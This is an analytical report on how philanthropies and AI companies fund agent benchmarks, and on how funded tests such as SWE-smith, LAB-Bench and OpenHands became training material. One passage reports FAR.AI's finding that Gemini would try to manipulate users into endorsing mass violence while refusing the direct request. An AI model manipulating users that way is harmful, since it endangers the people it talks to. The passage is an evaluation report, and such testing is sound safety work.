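### Foresight Institute and Schmidt Sciences

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year. Its grants typically range from $10,000 to a little over $300,000, so its largest grants are about the size of Open Philanthropy's smallest. Foresight accepts applications all year and aims to decide on them within eight weeks of each quarterly deadline.

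Its call on security technologies seeks "privacy-preserving, decentralizing approaches to AI auditing, governance and cooperation", including more efficient zero-knowledge proofs. One project it has funded built realistic capture-the-flag scenarios to measure how well language models hack. Unlike many contest puzzles, the scenarios are stateful, so the agent's actions change the system it is attacking.

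A second Foresight call, on automating research and forecasting, covers tools that generate benchmarks and evaluate models. It has funded a project that uses language models to judge how reliable scientific findings are, a subject close to that of the Center for Open Science's grant. The call also supports open-source "AI scientists" that could devise and run experiments, whereas Open Philanthropy refused in 2023 to fund projects mainly meant to build better agents. Foresight wants this technology to be widely available rather than controlled by a few, and asks applicants to address the risk of misuse.

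Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, put $10 million into 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). The programme was for "the fundamental science critical to understanding the safety properties of AI systems", which is much broader than measuring what models can do. Two of the projects went to Kang and Li, both at Illinois. The programme's first result was a group of researchers rather than a dataset, and it is hard to say which later benchmarks came from it.

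### A fund that AI companies help to pay for

AI companies and philanthropies jointly finance the AI Safety Fund. The fund's *RFP* (November 2024) on cybersecurity offered $350,000 to $600,000 each for eight to ten projects across cybersecurity and biosecurity, which implies a total of $2.8 million to $6 million.

The fund wanted "realistic evaluations of AI cyberoffense", such as tests of whether a model can find new flaws or automate a complicated attack. It requested uplift trials with comparison groups that have only the internet, ordinary tools or an expert coach. It also suggested studying fraud that relies on psychology, and forecasting AI's effect on the number of attacks.

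Projects could last at most a year. This gives researchers little time for something as elaborate as a full kill chain, but the results should arrive before the models they describe are obsolete. It is unclear which public benchmarks the round produced.

Company funding raises a worry about independence because the companies' own models are being tested. The fund states that it is independent of its funders and that criticism of them won't count against an applicant. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy. These rules help with the choice of projects, but they can't remove the companies' influence over whether the fund continues. A university that hopes for another grant may also soften its criticism without being asked.

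By early 2026, some donors were paying for tests that a regulator would use. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, backed a $500,000 grant for the research nonprofit FAR.AI to develop evaluations of manipulation for the European Union's AI Office. In an earlier test, FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when asked directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI's test measured what a model was willing to do, which the 2023 call had excluded.

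## Did paying for agent benchmarks speed up agents?

Google used FAR.AI's test to make Gemini less manipulative. Developers can similarly use tests of ability to make models more capable, which was the main argument against the 2023 call. Cotra accepted that this would happen to some degree. When she asked specialists for their opinions before the launch, she wrote that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits outweighed that harm.

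### How a test can speed up what it measures

A benchmark can attract investment, because an agent that does well on accounting tasks might be sold as a product. It also gives developers a target, since a team can try two training methods and keep the one that scores higher.

The most direct way for a benchmark to speed up agent development is through training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. This requires a task, an environment and a grader, which are also the parts of an agent benchmark. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from Epoch AI, describe training and benchmarking as two uses of the same product.

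Some of what the funder wanted in a benchmark also makes for good training material. Common training methods compare attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all its attempts succeed or all of them fail. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $k$ independent attempts, the chance of a useful mixture is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

If a model makes 64 attempts at a task it solves 2% of the time, it has a 73% chance of producing a mixture of successes and failures. For a task it solves 0.1% of the time, the chance is only 6%. Trainers therefore want tasks at many levels of difficulty, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that a good environment has "a smooth gradient". The funder had asked for a continuous scale so that people could see progress coming, but such a scale also helps models improve.

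### Asking 47 specialists

Cotra's survey was meant to guard against a problem described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Suppose several well-meaning people could each take a step that affects everyone, and each judges its value separately. If the step is harmful, most of them may see that, but it will still happen if one of them overestimates its value and goes ahead. The more people who could act, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake.

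In their model, the true value of the step is $V^*$, and each of $N$ people estimates it with an independent random error. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person wrongly thinks a harmful step is good is

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N.$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the step's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, a single person goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

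Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position talk to one another, demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or defer to the group. Cotra did something close to deferring. She sent the survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk for several years, and 30 replied, including Bostrom.

Asked for their first instinct, 16 liked the plan and 11 felt torn. Their considered views were more favourable:

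| View of the plan, ignoring other uses of the money | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the plan, a majority (25 of the 47) would still have been in favour.

The choice of the 47 is a bigger problem. One critic argued that an independent party should have run the survey, since Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, picked the sample herself, and opened her request with "I want to launch". The form disclosed that she could see who gave each answer, so anyone hoping for a grant from Open Philanthropy had a reason to be polite. Cotra tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and she invited suggestions for others to ask. But the respondents included her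 husband, Paul Christiano, whose former organisation had produced the tasks she wanted others to imitate.

The survey is good evidence that Cotra was not an outlier among her colleagues, but much weaker evidence that they were right. Averaging many opinions removes errors only if the errors are independent, and people who have spent years in a small field, reading the same essays, may all make the same mistake about whether measurement helps. Even a perfectly run survey of this group would have had this weakness. The respondents also judged an early draft that combined the benchmark call with its companion, so nobody judged the benchmark call on its own.

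The written answers were more useful than the totals. Soares, who doubted that evaluations would lead to a good response, had "no idea" whether the plan was good. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but said the plan's value depended on "how much 'frontier agency' research this would incentivize or directly fund". Habryka thought fine-tuning runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine, but spending $5 million to train leading models in a wide range of games seemed bad. Jonathan Uesato was confident that the plan was good, and even more confident about tests of dangerous abilities, because they were less closely tied to making models generally better.

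The grants appear to have met the literal part of Habryka's condition, since the largest known one was $2.9 million. The part about incentives is harder to check, because it depends on what other people did with the results.

### Grants to people who build agents

In July 2024, a critic pointed out on an online forum that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who develop agents. Narasimhan, who led the Princeton project, had written that his goal was "to build intelligent agents". Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, had co-founded All Hands AI, a company whose main product was OpenDevin, an open-source agent for writing software. Another commenter thought the Carnegie Mellon grant looked like direct funding for OpenDevin. OpenDevin later became OpenHands, the scaffold used to run tests for several of the funded benchmarks.

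The funder anticipated this question. Max Nadeau, who helped write the call, discussed it at a webinar for applicants in November 2023. He said some work on agents was unavoidable, because a team needs a capable agent to show what existing models can do, but he expected that "the majority of the effort is spent on performing the measurement".

In reply to the critic, Owen Cotton-Barratt thought it could be sensible to pay for the useful part of someone's work even if the rest was harmful. Benchmarks suit this arrangement quite well because a funder can easily tell whether it got one. The grant might also draw the professor's attention away from building agents. Cotton-Barratt expected that developers would have other targets without these benchmarks, whereas people trying to understand the state of AI had few good alternatives. He was still mildly sceptical about the grants, mostly because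 he expected the benchmarks to be underwhelming.

The published acknowledgements don't support the charge that the grants directly funded agents. Xu and colleagues credit Open Philanthropy for TheAgentCompany, which is a benchmark, as the grant required. At Princeton, *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the university's best-known programming agent, credits Oracle and the US National Science Foundation. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which tests whether AI systems can repair software with a visual side, credits both of those funders and Open Philanthropy. It appeared five months after Narasimhan's grant and may well be what the grant paid for.

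However, acknowledgements show only the support a team reported. A grant for a benchmark can free other money for building agents. A benchmark that runs its tests in OpenHands also publicizes OpenHands.

### From tests to training data

The clearest case of a funded benchmark becoming training material comes from FutureHouse. In *Aviary*, Siddharth Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024) used public questions from LAB-Bench to train an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model. For questions about DNA sequences, they gave the agent laboratory software and first trained it to imitate 2,841 successful runs. Then they had it attempt the tasks itself and trained it on its successes, repeating this eight times.

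Before training, the agent solved 1% of the sequence questions. After training, it matched an agent built on the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet when tested on questions it hadn't seen. Taking its most common answer over hundreds of attempts raised its accuracy to 89%, slightly above the best earlier result, which came from the US and UK institutes' tests of Claude. Each attempt cost about a hundredth as much as one with Claude. On questions about research papers, training raised the small model's accuracy from 30% to 72%.

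This fitted FutureHouse's aim of automating science. But within six months of its release, a dataset that governments were using to look for biological risk was also used to train a cheap model, which then did better on part of the same test. It is less clear how much the training improved the agent's laboratory skills. The agent did worse on new questions than on those it had trained on, and Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that the real test is whether such agents can make discoveries. They credit Eric and Wendy Schmidt for supporting the work, so Open Philanthropy seems to have helped pay for the questions rather than the training.

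In software, the main link is *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a method for producing training tasks in bulk. It introduces bugs into working programs, for example by asking a language model to rewrite a function badly. A bug becomes a task if it makes the program fail one of its own automatic tests, and an agent solves the task by making the test pass again. The method produced about 50,000 tasks for $1,360 and roughly 20 hours of one person's work. Training on 5,016 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs raised an open model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%, then a record for open models.

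The team, mostly from Stanford and Princeton, thanks Open Philanthropy and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but does not name a grant. Narasimhan is not an author. If the money came from the 2023 call, funding this work is hard to reconcile with the rule against projects whose main aim is better agents. But the grant may have paid only for SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of 300 tasks in nine programming languages that the same paper introduced.

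Commercial developers soon used both parts. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how its Qwen team built on SWE-smith and three similar projects to produce about 800,000 training tasks. The report's opening chart compares the finished model with its rivals on SWE-bench Multilingual and other tests, and the team also used that benchmark to track how the model's score rose with more training. Alibaba therefore got training material, a target and a way to advertise its model from a single paper, one of whose authors worked on Qwen.

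| Work | Link to Open Philanthropy | Known use in developing agents |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | Product of the 2023 call | FutureHouse trained a small model on it |
| SWE-smith | Team thanks the funder, grant unnamed | Alibaba expanded it into more training tasks |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Same paper as SWE-smith | Alibaba tracked and advertised progress with it |
| OpenHands | Its co-founder led a funded benchmark | Alibaba and Nvidia trained models with it |
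| SWE-agent | Some of the team later thanked the funder | Alibaba generated training runs with it |
| TheAgentCompany | Carnegie Mellon's benchmark grant | None known |

OpenHands spread especially widely. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia trained its model inside OpenHands by having it repair real software and rewarding it when the repairs passed the tests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes similar training. A grantee's agent thus became part of how companies train models, but the grant may not have helped, because OpenHands was already All Hands AI's flagship project when critics noticed the grant.

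All these examples come from developers that publish their methods. The companies with the strongest models mostly don't, so they could have trained on any of the funded benchmarks without outsiders knowing.

### A small part of a large market

By 2025, companies were buying training environments in large quantities. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counted more than 35 firms that sold them. Copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. At that price, 200 sites would cost $4 million, more than any single grant under the call.

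Estimates of total spending vary enormously:

| Buyer or funder | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $25 million over several years | All grants under the 2023 call |
| Anthropic, as estimated by Wing | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Environments for coding and using computers |
| Anthropic, as reported by The Information | Over $1 billion in a year, under discussion | Training environments of all kinds |
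| Six largest Chinese AI developers | About $500 million a year | All work bought from US data-labelling firms |

The billion-dollar figure that Barber and Denain cite comes from a plan under discussion in September 2025. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, from a venture capital firm, gives the much lower estimate of actual spending. The Chinese figure comes from Forbes, as reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, and covers much more than environments. If Anthropic spent the full billion in one year, the entire call would equal 2.5% of that. If Wing is right, the two programmes were roughly similar in size.

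Most of the grants were also for subjects that companies in this market cared less about, such as hacking and biology. The six grants for software, data, office and legal work, and making money totaled about $3 million. Companies also seem to have wanted training far more than measurement. An employee of one seller told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

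But spending is a poor measure of influence here. SWE-smith cost less than a laptop to generate, and Alibaba could use it for free. A public dataset can help every developer, while an exclusive environment helps only the company that buys it. Free material probably helps smaller and open developers most, because the richest companies can commission their own. It could therefore narrow the leaders' advantage even if it does little to improve the best models.

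### What would have happened anyway?

Developers had good substitutes for the software datasets. SWE-Gym, which came out four months before SWE-smith, has 2,438 tasks, and *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes it as one of the first open training environments for software agents. When *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compared the two under identical conditions, SWE-smith produced slightly worse results despite having many more tasks. SWE-Gym has some connection to the grantees, since *Arctic-SWE* (2026) lists Neubig as a SWE-Gym author, but nothing links it to an Open Philanthropy grant.

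Others with no visible connection to the funder had the same idea. SWE-rebench automatically turned records of past software repairs into 21,336 tasks, and, according to Kourabi and Patel, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. SWE-bench, whose format many of these projects copied, came out before the 2023 call had paid for anything. Commercial interest was so strong that somebody would almost certainly have produced tasks like SWE-smith's fairly soon.

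Suppose a dataset makes the whole field progress faster by a fraction $s$, and someone else would have published an equivalent $L$ months later. The dataset then brings later systems forward by about $sL$ months. If $s$ is 5% and $L$ is six months, later systems arrive 0.3 months earlier, or about nine days. Both numbers are guesses, and 5% seems high for any one dataset. Bringing powerful agents forward by a year would take a much larger speedup or a much longer wait for the substitute.

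The same reasoning also reduces the funder's credit. If someone else would soon have built Cybench or LAB-Bench, the grants gave governments better information only a few months sooner. Cotton-Barratt argued that the two cases differ because developers have plenty of targets and the public has few good tests. That seems right for hacking and biology, where governments quickly adopted the funded benchmarks and companies had less commercial reason to pay for them. It is less convincing for software engineering, where companies wanted the tests anyway. The call probably sped up agents slightly, mostly through work on software, and the grants with the weakest safety case created most of that risk.

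### Keeping tests out of training

The simplest remedy is to keep a benchmark private, as *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* suggested to applicants in 2023. Developers can't train a model directly on a private test, but its format can still spread. Anyone who reads how SWE-smith works can apply the method to other programs, and few sceptics would trust a benchmark that kept even its method secret. Private sets are therefore better at keeping scores reliable than at preventing acceleration.

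Benchmark questions are also hard to keep private. FutureHouse held back 49 of its questions about research papers, then released them with *Aviary*. It had put a "canary" in the public questions, a distinctive string that lets developers find a test in their training data and remove it. But *Aviary* reports that other websites had copied the questions without the string, so models may well have learned them.

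Delaying publication would reduce the head start that a dataset gives developers. A funder could let government testers use a benchmark for six months before anyone else sees it. The delay would be a serious drawback for tests that last less than two years, as LAB-Bench and Cybench did in their main roles. Outsiders would also find errors later. Public access let Carlini discover that CORE-Bench had been marking correct answers wrong.

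Choosing different subjects or formats for benchmarks may do more good. Uesato preferred testing dangerous abilities, and the 2025 call adopted that preference, although AI research fits this approach poorly because it is both dangerous and commercially valuable. Tests that need human graders are also much less convenient for training, which requires thousands of scored attempts, but most grantees had chosen automatic grading.

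Stricter limits on agent building would be risky because a model with a weak scaffold can score far below its ability, as GPT-4o did on CORE-Bench. A narrower rule would let teams build any agent they need to measure a model properly, but require the funder's approval before they release training data or trained models. If a grant from the call paid for SWE-smith, this rule would have applied to it without weakening anyone's test.
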